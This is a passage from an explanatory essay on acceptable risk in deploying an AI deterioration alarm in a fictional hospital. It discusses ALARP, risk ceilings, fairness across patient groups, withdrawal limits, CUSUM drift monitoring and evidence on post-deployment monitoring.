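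The obvious measure is to keep using the chart alongside the alarm. Suppose this takes £100,000 worth of nurses' time a year and prevents one death every two years by catching group B patients whom the alarm misses. At HSE's 2001 benchmark of about £1 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £500,000 a year, so the hospital has to keep the chart. But if the only remedy cost £50 million, ALARP could allow the hospital to leave group B worse off.

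**A fixed ceiling** means that nobody may face more than a set level of risk, whatever the benefits to others. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker's risk of death and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It treats risks below one in a million as broadly acceptable. These figures are guidelines, and HSE also considers whether some people face a higher risk than the average. The average risk of death from gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, but tenants faced a greater risk if their landlords skipped safety checks, so HSE took enforcement action.

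A ceiling on missed patients protects group B best, but it can rule out every available option. If the hospital set the ceiling at 25% for every group, it could use neither the alarm alone, which misses 30% in group B, nor the chart alone, which misses more than 27% in group A. A factory that exceeds a safety limit can end the risk by closing, but a hospital can't end the risk by rejecting the alarm, because patients will deteriorate with or without it.

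HSE's framework sets a ceiling on risk and applies ALARP below it. The hospital could similarly require that no group be worse off than it was with the chart, then reduce the remaining risk as far as reasonably practicable.

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act used stricter wording, requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) preferred ALARP, arguing that the proposal would let a vaguely defined "state of the art" determine how much risk society bears. HSE similarly objects to requiring the best available technology everywhere, because furniture factories would then have to be as clean as those that produce medicines.

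### Reject, repair, restrict or release

Rejecting the alarm also carries a risk. If the 10,000 admissions cover a year, the alarm would flag about four more deteriorating patients a month than the chart does. HSE warns of "paralysis by analysis", where people use the need for more information as an excuse to postpone a decision. But the hospital has not yet shown that the alarm improves patients' outcomes, so it can't count those four patients as harmed by the delay.

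Repairing the alarm would delay its release, but the fix for late blood results is simple. Once results are more than two hours late, nurses can go back to the chart, which does not use blood tests. The chart catches 73% of the patients who deteriorate (interval 70% to 76%), compared with 68% for the alarm when results are four hours late. Because the hospital chose the two-hour limit using these records, it should retest the repaired system on newer ones.

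The hospital could restrict the alarm to group A and use only the chart for group B. This would catch 720 patients, more than either method catches alone. But the hospital would have to treat patients differently because of their group, which may be illegal and would be hard to explain to them. It could catch at least as many patients by using both methods for everyone and having nurses respond to either. This could nearly double the number of false alarms, so the hospital would have to repeat its test with nurses.

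The medical director decides to repair the alarm, retest it, run a silent trial, and then release it on two wards if the results are good enough. The chart and the nurses' rounds stay in place. Patients in group B keep their existing protection as long as nurses keep using the chart, but it is still unclear whether the alarm is fair. Permission lapses after three months unless the director renews it, so the trial can't become permanent because nobody reviewed it.

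### Limits that trigger withdrawal

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, argue that remaining risk is acceptable only if it is limited and justified and people can revise their assessment of it. For the hospital, this means deciding before launch what it will measure, which results will make it switch off the alarm, and who has the authority to do so.

Sensitivity, though an obvious measure, can fall because the alarm is working. If nurses responded so well that half of the 710 patients the alarm catches never deteriorated, the records would show 355 patients caught and 190 missed, a sensitivity of 65%. A rule to withdraw the alarm below 70% would then switch it off because nurses had responded to it and prevented deterioration.

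Counting missed patients avoids this problem. If the two wards have a fifth of the hospital's patients, about 15 patients there deteriorate each month and the alarm misses about three of them. The hospital could investigate every miss and switch the alarm off if it misses eight patients in a month. That would happen by chance about once in five years. If sensitivity fell to 50%, the alarm would miss seven or eight patients a month and probably reach the limit within two months.

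The hospital can notice some problems sooner by monitoring the alarm's inputs. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes research that uses CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations over time. Suppose the weekly average of a blood test is normally 100 and varies between about 96 and 104. New equipment raises it to 103, which would not look unusual in any single week. If a CUSUM chart adds up the amount by which each weekly average exceeds 101, its total grows by two a week and reaches a limit of ten after five weeks.

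Waiting for staff to report incidents is not enough. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that few people report problems with medical devices, and suggests that radiologists also check a random sample of the X-rays an AI system has called normal. The fictional hospital would learn less from random checks, because only about two in 100 patients without an alarm deteriorate. It can instead treat every unplanned transfer to intensive care without a prior alarm as an incident, whether or not anyone reports it.

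The tests a hospital needs to repeat depend on what has changed. A new model version requires all five tests. If the hospital extends the alarm to a ward with different patients, it has to measure sensitivity there, both overall and for each group. If many new nurses join, it should repeat the tests of understanding and response. The contract should let the hospital delay an update until testing is complete, and return to the previous version if the update performs worse.

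### How well monitoring works

Not all organisations monitor AI after deploying it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, reports that 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those hospitals did not continuously check for drift in data or performance. The review also reports that 47.4% did not evaluate accuracy after deployment.

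Without monitoring, some models deteriorate much more than others. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields deteriorated over time, but warns that this figure doesn't predict how many pathology tools will get worse. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found only minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model used by the US health system for military veterans. According to the paper, gradual drift is likely to be greater where patients are more diverse or care changes faster.

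There is much less evidence on whether monitoring prevents harm. Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into clinical use since 2019, but in *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) found few published accounts of practical experience with monitoring. The FDA sought public comments until December 2025 on which measures organisations use and what should trigger a response (Yoo and Bailey, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). At Clalit, monitoring did detect the new blood-test kit, but only after values had gradually shifted for months. The hospital therefore shouldn't drop the chart or cut the nurses' rounds just because it now monitors the alarm.
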